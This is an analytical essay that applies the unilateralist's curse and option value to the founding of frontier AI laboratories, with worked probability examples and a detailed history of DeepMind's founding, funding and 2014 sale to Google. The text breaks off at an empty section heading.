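# The founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as unilateral, hard-to-reverse acts

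## Two rules of caution: acting alone and acting irreversibly

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier laboratories, organisations that train some of the most capable AI systems. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several others announced OpenAI in December 2015, and Dario and Daniela Amodei started Anthropic in 2021 with a group of colleagues who had also left OpenAI. All three laboratories say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Some of the founders of each laboratory also said they feared what such a system might do, including ending humanity. A few people made each decision to found a laboratory, but everyone else lives with the effects, and the decisions have proved hard to undo. How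 sure should a small group be before taking such a step, and whom should it ask first?

Two existing ideas give at least a partial answer. The unilateralist's curse concerns acts that one party can take alone but that affect many others, who might disagree. Option value concerns acts that are costly or impossible to undo. Neither idea is specific to AI. The first is related to a problem in auction theory, and the second grew out of arguments over forests and dams.

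### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), a working paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduces the problem it named with an invented case. Twenty nations can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols into the atmosphere. Nineteen study the matter and decide against it. The twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and goes ahead, and the world's average temperature drops by almost a degree. The nineteen refusals have no effect because the most optimistic judgement decides the outcome. The journal version, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), keeps the same model.

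In the model, each of *N* parties can carry out some initiative alone, and the others cannot stop it. All want the common good, and each wants to act only if the initiative is good on balance. None knows its true value, *V*, so each forms an estimate equal to *V* plus a random error. The errors are independent and average out to zero. Each party then follows its own estimate without considering what the others may have concluded. Another condition is that the initiative has the same value whoever carries it out. This is doubtful for AI laboratories, since a founder may believe that the value of building AI depends mainly on who builds it.

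Take an initiative that is in truth harmful, so that *V* is below zero, and let *p* be the chance that one party's error is large enough to make it look beneficial. One party holds back with probability 1 − *p*. All *N* hold back with that probability multiplied by itself *N* times. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

As *N* grows, *P* approaches 1, unless the initiative is so bad that no possible error could make it look good.

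Bostrom and colleagues stress that nobody in this story is greedy or too optimistic on average, which separates the curse from ordinary selfishness and bias. The problem is the way many judgements turn into one outcome. They compare it with the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of the value of an oil field or a painting wins it and, for that reason, has probably paid too much. A theorem of Condorcet's shows that under certain conditions the average opinion of a group gets closer to the truth as the group grows. However, the highest opinion, which determines whether someone acts unilaterally, moves further from the truth.

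Bostrom and colleagues also apply the unilateralist's curse in reverse, to undertakings that need everybody and that any one party can block, such as a treaty that takes effect only once every signatory ratifies it. The most pessimistic party then decides the outcome, so good joint undertakings fail too often. A halt to AI development that worked only if every laboratory joined would have the same problem.

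### Five parties and a bad idea

Suppose the act's true value is −1 and each party's error in estimating it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two in three estimates fall within 1 of the true value. A party acts if its estimate is above 0, which means it must overestimate the value by more than 1. This happens 16% of the time.

The probability that the bad act happens is 16% with one party, about 50% with four, 58% with five and 82% with ten.

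The severity of the harm matters here only relative to the spread of opinion. If the act is worth −2 and the errors keep the same spread, a single party goes ahead about 2% of the time, and at least one of five parties does so about 11% of the time. At −3, the figure for five is below 1%. So the curse does little to promote obviously terrible acts, but it does promote acts that are moderately bad relative to how much sensible people disagree about them. Founding another AGI laboratory is plausibly such an act, since well-informed people have disagreed even about whether it would make the world safer or more dangerous.

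Good acts have no corresponding problem. If the act is worth +1, each party has an 84% chance of seeing that it is good, and at least one of five parties will almost certainly act. One or two overly cautious parties don't prevent the act, because any of the others can carry it out.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a remedy they call the principle of conformity. Someone who acts for the common good, when others could also act alone, should lower their own likelihood of acting to the level that would remove the group's bias if everyone did the same. The principle doesn't specify how to do this, and the several possible methods require quite different things of a would-be founder.

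The obvious precaution is to talk first. If the parties share their data and reasoning, they may resolve some of their disagreement. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop work on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety, and the moratorium held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975 produced guidelines. But talking takes time, the parties may not know who the others are, and sometimes just telling people about the plan does the harm. People also quite often still disagree after hearing the same facts and arguing them through.

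A party that cannot talk to the others can still set a higher threshold for acting, using the same reasoning as a sensible bidder at an auction. Its decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, in which case everybody else has considered the act and judged it bad. The party should therefore estimate what the act is worth given that its own estimate is the highest, and that value is lower than its raw estimate. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best threshold is 0.54 with two parties and about 1 with four, assuming that the parties start out thinking good and bad acts are equally likely and that the spread of true values equals the spread of errors.

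In the example of the five parties, a bar of about 0.83 brings the chance of the bad act back down to 16%, the figure for one party alone. The bar prevents very few good acts. An act truly worth +1 still happens about 98% of the time, more often than if a single party decided with no special caution. This is because five parties have five chances to notice that the idea is good, and the stricter bar reduces that advantage only slightly.

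The parties can also vote. A majority vote replaces the highest estimate with the middle one, and no single enthusiast can move the middle very far. The comparison for five parties, worked out on the assumptions above, looks like this:

| Who decides, and how | Act worth −1 goes ahead | Act worth +1 goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone, acting on any estimate above 0 | 15.9% | 84.1% |
| Five parties, each acting on any estimate above 0 | 57.8% | over 99.9% |
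| Five parties, each demanding an estimate above about 0.83 | 15.9% | 98.5% |
| Five parties, majority vote | 3.1% | 96.9% |
| Five parties, pooling their estimates and acting on the average | 1.3% | 98.7% |

Where a real vote is impossible, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one, and acting only if you judge that most of those able to act would be in favour. A founder could do this in complete secrecy, so it is the least demanding form of the principle, and skipping it is the hardest to excuse. It depends on an honest guess about other people's views, and people tend to overestimate how many others agree with them. It still helps if the parties most eager to act realise that they are the most eager. The slogan for these last methods is "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that people keep their opinions but give up the right to act on them alone.

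Every voting method requires deciding who votes. Bostrom and colleagues start with everyone able to carry out the act, mostly because that group is often easy to identify, but they raise problems with this choice and leave them unresolved. Millions of people may bear the effects without being able to act, and it seems odd to give them no say. Some people lack the ability because they judged the act a bad idea early on and never prepared for it. Somebody who concluded in 2005 that AGI was too dangerous to attempt, and went into another line of work, would have no vote in a poll of people capable of starting an AGI laboratory, so the poll would be biased towards yes. A party that intends to go ahead whatever the result arguably deserves no vote.

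The model's least realistic assumption may be that each party acts on its own first impression. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on LessWrong (a forum where many people who worry about advanced AI write), works out what happens when the parties also consider what the others' choices imply. Suppose fifteen researchers must each decide whether to publish the same paper, which is as likely to be harmful as beneficial, and each has a private impression that is right 75% of the time. If they all followed their impressions, a harmful paper would be published 99% of the time. But a researcher might reason that her choice matters only if the other fourteen stay silent, that their silence would be evidence that the paper is harmful, and that she should therefore stay silent too. If everyone reasoned this way, silence would no longer be evidence of anything, and she might as well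 trust her impression. The reasoning is stable only when each researcher with a favourable impression publishes with a certain probability, about 15% in a group of fifteen.

This is a limited improvement. By the post's formulas, a harmful paper is published about 43% of the time, and a good paper goes unpublished 18% of the time. A majority vote among the same fifteen people would go wrong in fewer than 2% of cases. Reasoning alone about the curse undoes part of its harm, while talking it over undoes nearly all of it, as long as the fifteen people's opinions are independent.

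### Shared errors and mixed motives

The people who could have founded an AGI laboratory in 2010 or 2015 may well not have formed their judgments independently. There were few of them, and people in a small group tend to read the same books and adopt one another's mistakes. Bostrom and colleagues mention in an endnote that real parties will have information that is not independent, and that accounting for this would need a far more complicated model.

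By a rough calculation, if all the parties made exactly the same error, the chance of the bad act would be 16% regardless of their number. If half of the variance in each party's error comes from a shared source, the figure for five parties is about 41%, against 58% with fully independent errors. Shared error therefore weakens the unilateralist's curse, but it also makes a majority vote less effective as a remedy. With the same degree of sharing, a majority vote approves the bad act about 11% of the time instead of 3%. A comment under another LessWrong post, *The unilateralist's curse is mostly good*, gives the example of a population most of whom follow one guru. Anything the guru favours then counts as the majority view, and anything he opposes looks like reckless unilateralism, even if all the people outside his following reached the opposite conclusion by separate routes. In such a case,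 the number of independent judgements behind a view is a better guide than the number of people who hold it.

The model assumes that every party cares only about the common good, and few founders of companies fit that description completely. Suppose that founding brings each potential founder something privately worth half a unit, such as money, fame or the most interesting work. A party then acts whenever its estimate of the public value is above −0.5. For the act worth −1, the chance that one party goes ahead rises from 16% to 31%, and the chance that at least one of five does so rises from 58% to 84%. Part of that increase is separate from the curse, since a lone party with the same private interest would also act too often. Bostrom and colleagues make the same distinction in their endnotes, and they also treat a general tendency to optimism as a separate source of error that adds to the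 curse. These sources are hard for an outsider judging a founding to tell apart, because a founder with mixed motives and a founder with an unlucky estimate would both sincerely report that it seemed worth doing.

The condition that it makes no difference who acts causes the most trouble. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to AGI between two developers, each of which may believe that its own safeguards are better than its rival's. If a developer believes this, the more it fears a catastrophe, the smaller the prize needed to make it move first, even if its own safety work is inadequate. The paper presents this as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, but the mechanism is different and, if anything, worse. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, pessimism about an act keeps a party from taking it, whereas in the race, pessimism about the technology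 pushes a developer to build it because it believes a less safe rival would otherwise do so. A single planner acting for both developers would count the catastrophe twice, since both would suffer it.

### Option value

The second rule deals with time and comes from two 1974 papers about when to give up something natural that nobody can replace. One is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and the other is *Investment decisions under uncertainty* by the French economist Claude Henry. Henry's example is the planned ring road around Paris and the public forests in its way. The usual method at the time was to replace each uncertain future benefit with its average and then compare the totals. Henry showed that anyone who does this will take irreversible decisions too often, even if they have no dislike of risk.

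The reason is that averaging leaves out the chance to change one's mind. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, explains this with a forest that its owner may clear for farming now or later. In the chapter's invented figures, an owner who waits and then keeps the forest gets 320 if it turns out to contain something precious and 60 if it does not. Waiting and then clearing it yields 140 either way. The owner who waits can therefore keep the forest if it proves precious and clear it if it does not, a choice that is lost once the land has been cleared. Economists call the gain from being able to choose later, with better information, quasi-option value, or simply option value.

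The argument for waiting requires uncertainty, an act that is hard to undo, and a prospect of learning something by waiting. If nobody will ever find out what is in the forest, waiting gains nothing. The OECD chapter adds that waiting can itself be hard to reverse. Its example is climate policy, but the point applies at least as well to AI. A government that postpones costly measures until the science improves keeps its money available, but meanwhile the planet continues to warm, which is also irreversible.

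Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, ask what makes an act irreversible beyond the trivial sense in which every act is. Their example is the geysers of Yellowstone. A legislature could reverse a decision to keep them as a park by repealing a law, but tapping their heat for power stations would in time lower the underground pressure, and no engineer could bring Old Faithful back. They also distinguish between what is irreversible for an investor and for everyone else. A manufacturer who builds too large a factory cannot get the money back, but society is hardly affected. Other private decisions have lasting effects that fall mainly on other people.

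The founders of a laboratory might be able to close it with fairly little loss to themselves, but that would not undo its effects. Its methods would stay published, the people it trained would go to work elsewhere, and any competitors it had provoked would remain. Fisher and Krutilla make a similar point about a dam in fragile country. Removing the dam does not restore the valley, because the silt behind it has already changed the ground.

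Economists soon applied the idea to ordinary business. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, observed that firms usually cannot recover an investment but can usually delay it, so they have reason to wait for news about prices and markets. By then, anyone trained in corporate finance might have come across the argument.

### The statement for altruists, and matters of degree

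Schubert and Garfinkel (2017), in *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value*, applied the rule to the strategy of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out by evidence and argument how to do the most good. The movement could ally itself with a political party, grow large, or decide that strict honesty had too many drawbacks, and each of these steps would be much easier to take than to reverse. They define the reversibility of a step as the inverse of the direct cost of returning to where one was. A step that costs twice as much to undo is therefore half as reversible, and a step that nobody can undo has a reversibility of zero.

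Much of their article is about when the rule applies. A step that is good enough is worth taking even if it is permanent. Reversibility also makes no difference if one already knows what a step is worth, or can never find out. The rule matters in the many cases in between, where one is unsure now and expects to be less unsure later. They add a point that counts against founders in particular: steps that are hard to reverse are usually ones nobody in the group has taken before, so people tend to know least about the decisions they cannot correct.

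Schubert and Garfinkel also connect the two rules. When one member of a group can take a step that the whole group cannot undo, the problems compound. Even if every member is reluctant, the group is at risk if the opportunity keeps coming back. If there is a 5% chance each year that someone takes the irreversible step, the chance that it has happened after thirty years is 79%. The formula is the same as the one for the unilateralist's curse, with occasions in place of parties. The risk from a reversible step would not accumulate in this way, because the group could undo the step each time.

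The definition makes reversibility a matter of degree, but people often treat it as yes-or-no in everyday argument, a habit MichaelA (2023) tries to correct in *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. An effect can be reversible because it fades when one stops sustaining it, or because one can actively undo it, and he thinks the first is usually more important. An effect also counts as fading if the same thing would have happened a few years later anyway. Waiting, too, preserves the option to act only to some degree. Delay usually has a downside, and sometimes it means missing the only moment when the act was possible. Waiting therefore makes sense only if one expects to know more later, or expects the act itself to become a better idea. Sometimes one can instead run a smaller pilot, which shows how the full version would go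 and is easier to stop.

### Found now, or wait?

Suppose a group can found a laboratory today that has a 0.6 probability of doing good worth 10 and a 0.4 probability of doing harm worth 10. Founding it now has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, so a group that asked only whether the plan was good on balance would go ahead.

Now suppose the group waits a year, losing 1 unit of value, and knows by the end of the year which case it is in. It founds the laboratory in the good case and drops the plan in the bad one. The expected value of waiting is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5. This is 3 more than the expected value of founding today, and the difference is the option value the group would lose by founding today.

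A year of waiting seldom settles such a question completely. If it gives the group only a hint, the hint is worth the wait only if it has more than a 70% chance of being right. A founder in 2010, with no AGI in sight, could reasonably have asked what another year of thinking would reveal.

The calculation so far assumes there is no rival. Suppose there is a chance *q* that a rival takes the opportunity during the year, leaving the group with nothing to gain. The value of waiting falls to 6 × (1 − *q*) − 1, which is above 2 only if *q* is below one half. If the rival's laboratory would also do harm worth 5, which founding now would have prevented, the limit drops to about 27%. If the rival would arrive whatever the group did, that harm counts equally against founding now and waiting, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

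If there is again no rival and the laboratory can be closed, the laboratory can itself serve as the pilot. The group founds it today, sees how it turns out, and in the bad case shuts it down at a total loss of 2 instead of 10. Founding now is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 2 = 5.2, slightly more than waiting. If the total loss from closing it is more than 2.5, waiting is better again.

With both additions, and with *L* as the loss on closing, founding now is better whenever *L* is less than 2.5 + 15*q*. If the chance of a rival is one in five, founding now is still better as long as the loss on closing is below 5.5. If the chance is one in two, the group should go ahead even if it can never close the laboratory.

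The founders and their critics disagree about these two additions. A founder who is sure that someone less careful is about to do the same thing assumes a high *q*, and one who trusts the charter or the board to stop things in time assumes a low *L*. A critic doubts one or both assumptions. The figure of 5.2 also depends on trouble showing early enough and on the people in charge then closing the laboratory. If they would do so only half the time, founding now is worth 3.6 and waiting is better. With no rival, the group would need to be roughly 94% sure that it would be willing to stop. The later history of the three laboratories can partly show whether anyone could be that sure of an organisation with staff and investors.

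The presence of others who could act also counts in opposite directions under the two rules. Under the unilateralist's curse, it is a reason for caution, because their holding back is evidence that the act is a mistake. In the example with the rival, it is a reason for haste, because one of them may be about to act. The same people cannot both have judged the act unwise and be preparing to do it, and which was true in 2010, 2015 and 2021 is a question of fact. A founder who argues that somebody will do it anyway must also show that it matters who does it, since otherwise founding achieves little. The case then rests on the founder's belief that they would do it more safely than others, a belief especially prone to self-flattering error.

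### When each idea appeared

Option value had been in the economics journals for thirty-six years when DeepMind began in 2010. The idea that irreversibility comes in degrees was also well established. Fisher and Krutilla credit a 1964 paper by Burton Weisbrod with the remark that if something can be restored only at great expense, that is already a reason to keep the original. A founder in 2010 could easily have known the general rule, though nobody had yet rewritten it for people trying to do good with a new technology.

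The unilateralist's curse did not yet have that name in 2010. The 2013 working paper by Bostrom and colleagues cites a 2012 technical report with the phrase in its title by Stuart Armstrong, also of the Future of Humanity Institute, so the institute was using it by then. According to the article's Oxford publication page, the journal received it on 21 November 2014, accepted it on 12 June 2015 and put it online on 26 January 2016. OpenAI was announced in December 2015, between acceptance and publication, so its founders could have read the working paper but not the article in the journal.

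Schubert and Garfinkel's work was published on 17 March 2017, more than a year after OpenAI's founding and about four years before Anthropic's. By 2021, both rules and the warning that they compound had been published. Of the works most relevant to a decision like Anthropic's, only MichaelA's January 2023 post and the 2025 model of the race appeared too late for its founders to consider.

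## DeepMind, 2010: a laboratory founded before there was a debate

Two years before DeepMind began, one of its founders published a warning about machine intelligence. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), dealt mostly with the mathematics of an ideal learning agent, but in the last few pages before the appendices he asked whether building intelligent machines was a good idea. He wrote that humans dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, so a machine that clearly surpassed them would be a source of enormous power. Once someone had credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, he wrote, someone would soon build a much larger one. The result could be unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario", though he did not mention human extinction in those pages.

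He advised people to start talking about such machines before they looked imminent. If they waited until then, they would have no time left to discuss them properly, since societies are slow to settle moral questions and often take them up only after a technology has arrived. He named the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American charity started in 2000, as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem. Its principal researcher was Eliezer Yudkowsky, and it later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

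Legg gave a more specific forecast on 31 October 2009, in a lecture to about fifty people at Birkbeck College in London, at a meeting of the transhumanist society UKH+. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, recorded the final slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s very fast desktop computers would be common, and researchers would have powerful algorithms for layered neural networks and understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on brain-like AGI, and those with promising results would get time on the largest supercomputers, where an almost human-level program might suddenly become superhuman. Nobody would yet have a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the institute's term for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

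Wood considered two responses. Moving research effort into Friendly AI looked very hard to him, because researchers were working independently in many parts of the world. Relying on AGI to arrive later than Legg expected seemed reckless. He didn't consider starting another AGI group, which Legg did within a year.

In his year-end blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg gave 2025 as the most likely date for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as the average of his estimates, with a 90% chance of it arriving between 2018 and 2036. In 2011, with DeepMind already running, he answered emailed questions for LessWrong and called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he took the question to mean extinction within about a year of human-level AI. He answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and added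 that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

So at least one founder of DeepMind thought the technology he was working on might quite possibly kill everyone, and soon. His range also covers a factor of ten. Under the rule about irreversible acts, that much uncertainty is a reason to wait, provided waiting would reduce it. Legg doubted it would. Asked whether people should work out how to make AI provably friendly before solving AGI, he described a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers didn't agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be very shaky. On this view, the necessary knowledge comes from getting closer to building AGI.

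A LessWrong reader disagreed, arguing that working towards a concrete understanding of AGI isn't the same as trying to build one, since one could first understand a range of possible designs, verify that they were all safe, and explore only those. The distinction is sound, though in 2011 nobody knew how to do such a verification. It also matters to the choice to found a company, because a university group can stop at understanding AGI, but investors who have paid for an attempt to build it expect the company to try.

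### From a lecture to a company

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and computer game designer before he took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Legg was doing research at the university's Gatsby Unit, which specialises in the theory of how brains learn. Hassabis's biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that the two met at a lecture on safety. The lecture may have been one of Legg's own. He spoke on the singularity, the idea of runaway growth in machine intelligence, at the Gatsby Unit and at Birkbeck in 2009, but neither Wood's report nor Legg's year-end post mentions Hassabis.

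Suleyman, the third founder, came from outside the field. He was a friend of Hassabis's family who had helped set up a telephone helpline and worked on conflict resolution. Mallaby's biography, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), recounts that he joined after a pitch at a poker game.

The founders then needed money for a goal that few investors would consider. In August 2010 Hassabis and Legg spoke at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, the annual conference of the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky introduced them to Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who supported the institute and had spoken at its 2007 conference. Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became DeepMind's first major investor. Press reports later put its initial investment at £1.4 million, or about $2.25 million.

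Luke Nosek, a partner at the firm, championed the deal when most people saw AI as a dead end, as Shortform's *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026) recounts from another interview with Mallaby. Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets. The reasoning is standard in venture capital. A fund can lose no more than it invests, a few enormous successes pay for many failures, and investors can find those successes cheaply only where most others have declined to look.

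This is nearly the opposite of the principle of conformity, since a contrarian investor treats other people's refusal as a sign that the price is low. The two views conflict less here than they might, because the investors who turned away from AI mostly thought it wouldn't work, so their refusal was hardly evidence that it would be harmful. But DeepMind got its first money through a method for finding the most optimistic backer, and that method included no step for counting losses to anyone but the investors.

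### One careful group

Legg sketched a plan for safety in a 2009 blog post, before the company existed. A LessWrong user later shared the post as *2009 Shane Legg Funding Safe AGI*. As Legg understood the Singularity Institute, its members thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system had any hope of being safe. He compared this to betting on one horse, "and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation resembling a venture capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams, drop those that made no progress, and develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the organisation would shift its focus to making that team's design as safe as possible.

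Legg was arguing against a single design, but a single organisation would still own whichever design succeeded, and its leaders would decide when to turn from progress to safety. Hassabis similarly imagined gathering an elite group of scientists at a secluded research centre, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to work on a safe superintelligence. He was never part of the circle around the Singularity Institute, but he shared its assumption that the best chance of safety lay in one project far ahead of any other.

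This plan works only if the lead is long enough. If the safety work at the end takes two years, a laboratory three years ahead of its nearest rival can finish it and still be first, but a laboratory one year ahead must either stop the work halfway or let the rival overtake it. It was easy to believe in a long lead in 2010, when hardly anyone with substantial funding was trying to build AGI. But the lead had to exist at the end, perhaps fifteen years later, and Legg's own Halloween slide showed many research groups at work by then. The founders therefore needed AGI to be within reach, and they needed other capable people either to keep thinking it wasn't or to join DeepMind.

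To attract the best researchers and more money, DeepMind had to show that its approach worked, but each demonstration would also show competitors which approach to pursue. Legg had similarly expected in his thesis that the first credible demonstration would quickly lead to a bigger machine. In 2011 he added that awareness of the danger was too low, but that raising it could backfire because, by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race.

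If he was right, the founders had a safety reason for keeping quiet. But a group that keeps its plan quiet cannot find out what most other people would think of it, though the founders could still have asked a few people in confidence.

The plan also depended on trust. The best researchers and the richest backers had to accept that this group should lead, and that acceptance broke down after a meeting at SpaceX in August 2015. Mallaby told Mounk that each of the well-known laboratories began with the idea of being safer. The later ones compared themselves with an existing company, but in 2010 DeepMind's founders could compare themselves only with a careless developer that might emerge later, so nobody could check whether they were in fact more careful.

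### What the founders asked, and whom

Accounts of DeepMind's early days often mention Yudkowsky, Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who were all involved with the Singularity Institute. Each had too limited a part to support the conclusion that the founders consulted the people most worried about AI.

Yudkowsky introduced the founders to a wealthy investor. He knew what they wanted to do, and presumably didn't think it harmful enough to refuse. Legg had also previously won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. But there is no known record that the founders asked Yudkowsky whether an AGI company should exist, or that he set any conditions. Years later he wrote that he generally thought Hassabis understood the problem better than many people, though their views of it differed somewhat. He was more positive still about Legg, but didn't have the impression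 that Legg was in charge. An introduction based on one founder's views couldn't guarantee how the company would act if another founder made the decisions.

The founders asked Thiel for money. He could refuse to fund the company but could not forbid it, although a refusal from one of the few willing investors might have delayed it. He had to judge whether the investment was a good one. In late 2012 he declined to invest more, on the grounds that DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. This was the closest any early backer came to saying no, and neither of his reasons concerned danger.

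Tallinn was already donating to the safety cause in 2010, when MIRI (2010) thanked him as one of two major donors behind its winter fundraising drive, but he did not invest in DeepMind's first funding round. After a forum post described DeepMind as funded by Tallinn and Thiel, he called the sentence "moderately misleading" and explained that his investment fund had joined only the second and third rounds, ending up with about 1% of the company. DeepMind already existed when the fund invested, so he had no say as an investor in whether it should start, and a 1% stake might have gotten him a hearing from the founders but not the power to stop them.

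TIME reported that Legg would often talk to job applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. This was unusually frank, but it only gave applicants a choice about whether to join a company that already existed. Anyone alarmed enough could turn the job down, which would leave the laboratory staffed by people who found the prospect acceptable.

Nobody in these accounts says whether the founders should have gone ahead at all, which is the question that matters for a unilateral act. When Mounk asked why people build what they fear, Mallaby replied that the founders are an enlarged version of everyone else, since people are both excited and scared by technology and "take the trade". Most people take that trade mainly on their own behalf, as when they drive a car, but DeepMind's founders were taking it for everyone if Legg's 5% to 50% was anywhere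 near right.

### Objections, 2010 to 2013

Any objection to DeepMind's founding at the time has left little trace. The surviving criticisms are of Legg's reasoning or of other AGI projects. Carl Shulman, a researcher close to the Singularity Institute, commented on Legg's 2009 post, asking how Legg could be 90% confident in an eighteen-year window when people of comparable ability and knowledge disagreed. He said that Josh Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed very strongly. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right." Neither Shulman nor Legg asked whether someone with Legg's forecast ought to be trying to build AGI.

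Another developer did face public opposition that same autumn. *What Would It Take to Move Rapidly* (Goertzel, 2010) described the smallest team that Goertzel thought could make reasonably fast progress towards AGI with OpenCog, his open-source project. Later that month, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) reported that a recent post about his AI project, probably the earlier one, had attracted "a bunch of adversarial comments" from people influenced by the institute, although he was one of its advisers. The scary idea was that an AGI built without a proof of its safety would very probably end the human race.

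The arguments against building AGI existed in October 2010, and within weeks of DeepMind's founding some people were willing to put them to a developer in public. Goertzel was easy to criticize because he published his plans and budget on a blog, while DeepMind published very little about itself in its first years. Legg's good standing with the institute may also have helped DeepMind avoid such criticism, though this is a guess.

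Most experts also thought AGI was remote, so they had little reason to object to a project they expected to fail. Even people who took AGI seriously could regard a single company as negligible. In *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a LessWrong thread from before the institute changed its name in 2013, a commenter estimated that about ten thousand researchers worked in fields related to AI and so produced at least ten thousand years of effort every year. The commenter accepted that private projects might be more promising than academic ones, but doubted that they were a hundred times more promising. On these figures, a company with fifty researchers would supply half a percent of the yearly effort, and its researchers would have to be two hundred times as productive as the average to match the rest of the field.

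This estimate wrongly counts everyone in the field as working towards AGI. Most of the ten thousand were working on narrower problems, so a company that aimed directly at AGI could matter far more than its share of the headcount.

Some of those who did want AGI were also hard to identify. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no presence on the internet and didn't mention AGI in their papers because they feared that academic colleagues would think them cranks. Anyone who wanted to hold a vote among potential founders, even an imaginary one, would have had trouble listing them.

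The most awkward reason for the silence is that the Singularity Institute also wanted to build AI. It had started in 2000 with that aim, and Yudkowsky's concern about the danger grew out of the attempt. In a later statement, discussed on LessWrong in *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, the institute sought money for two research fellows to explore self-modifying AI in theory and practice. It wanted to make progress in-house and use that progress to interest other researchers in the safety of self-improving systems, which it hoped would create a scientific field.

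Yudkowsky confirmed the wider ambition years later. A former MIRI researcher had written that the institute's leaders thought DeepMind would not stop dangerous research even for good reasons, and that it was therefore reasonable to develop precursors to AGI in-house and compete to build AGI first. Yudkowsky did not remember making the claim about DeepMind and doubted that he would have. He thought someone might have made milder points, such as that Hassabis might be unable to overrule Google's chief executive, or that many of DeepMind's researchers would protest if the company published less. He also wrote that he had never been shy about saying he would build AGI himself if he could, and that "it's looking less hopeful in 2020 than in 2010". These exchanges show that he was still hopeful in 2010, but they took place too long after the founding to be evidence about private objections at the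 time.

The strongest critics of careless AGI development shared DeepMind's founding assumption that a careful few might have to build AGI first. They therefore could not easily tell its founders that no small group should attempt AGI on its own authority. They could argue about who should build it and with what kind of design, which is roughly what Legg and the institute had been doing in 2009.

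For the same reason, their silence is weak evidence of whether the founding was wise. The prize to Legg, the conference where the founders spoke and the introduction to their first investor all came from one small circle. If its members were wrong about the idea of a single careful project, they were probably all wrong, and no one within the circle would have corrected the error.

### Closing a small company

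In its first year DeepMind was about as easy to reverse as an AGI laboratory can be. It had three founders, a small staff and one main investor, and it had published no results that others could copy. The direct cost of undoing the founding, Schubert and Garfinkel's measure of reversibility, was a few million dollars at most and some interrupted careers. If the founders had closed the company in 2011, their researchers would mostly have gone back to universities, and competitors would have learned almost nothing.

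One investor's power to cut off the money was probably little extra safeguard, because a backer who loses interest in a growing laboratory is more likely to push it towards a richer owner than to close it. When Thiel declined to invest further in late 2012, the founders found money elsewhere rather than wind the company down or make do with less. Salaries and computing costs were rising, Hassabis disliked spending time on fundraising, and in January 2014 the company became part of Google.

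By around the end of 2013, closing DeepMind would no longer have stopped what it had started. That December its researchers published a program that learned to play seven Atari video games from only the screen images and the score. Two years earlier Legg had said that one sign of human-level AI getting close would be a machine that learned a very wide range of games from raw perception and transferred what it had understood from one game to another. The Atari program met only part of this test, because it learned each game from scratch. But other researchers could now read how it worked, and both Google and Facebook wanted to buy the company. If the founders had closed the company that month, the method would have stayed public and the two bidders would probably have hired most of the staff.

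One could argue for an earlier date, because by late 2012 neural networks were winning image recognition contests and Thiel already thought the field too mainstream, so large companies might have turned to AGI without DeepMind. But DeepMind's distinctive work, which combined such networks with learning from reward, stayed mostly inside the company until the Atari paper appeared. For about three years after the founding, the founders could therefore have undone most of what they had begun by closing the company.

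## DeepMind's sale to Google and its attempts to leave, 2014 to 2019

By the end of 2013 DeepMind's founders could no longer undo what they had started, but they still controlled the company. They sold it to Google in January 2014 because money was short. IMD's *Inside the rebel mind of Google's AI pioneer* (2021) gives the price as a reported $600 million, and other press reports put it at about $650 million. As with the founding, a handful of people made a decision that proved very hard to undo, but this time they attached conditions.

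### Three bidders

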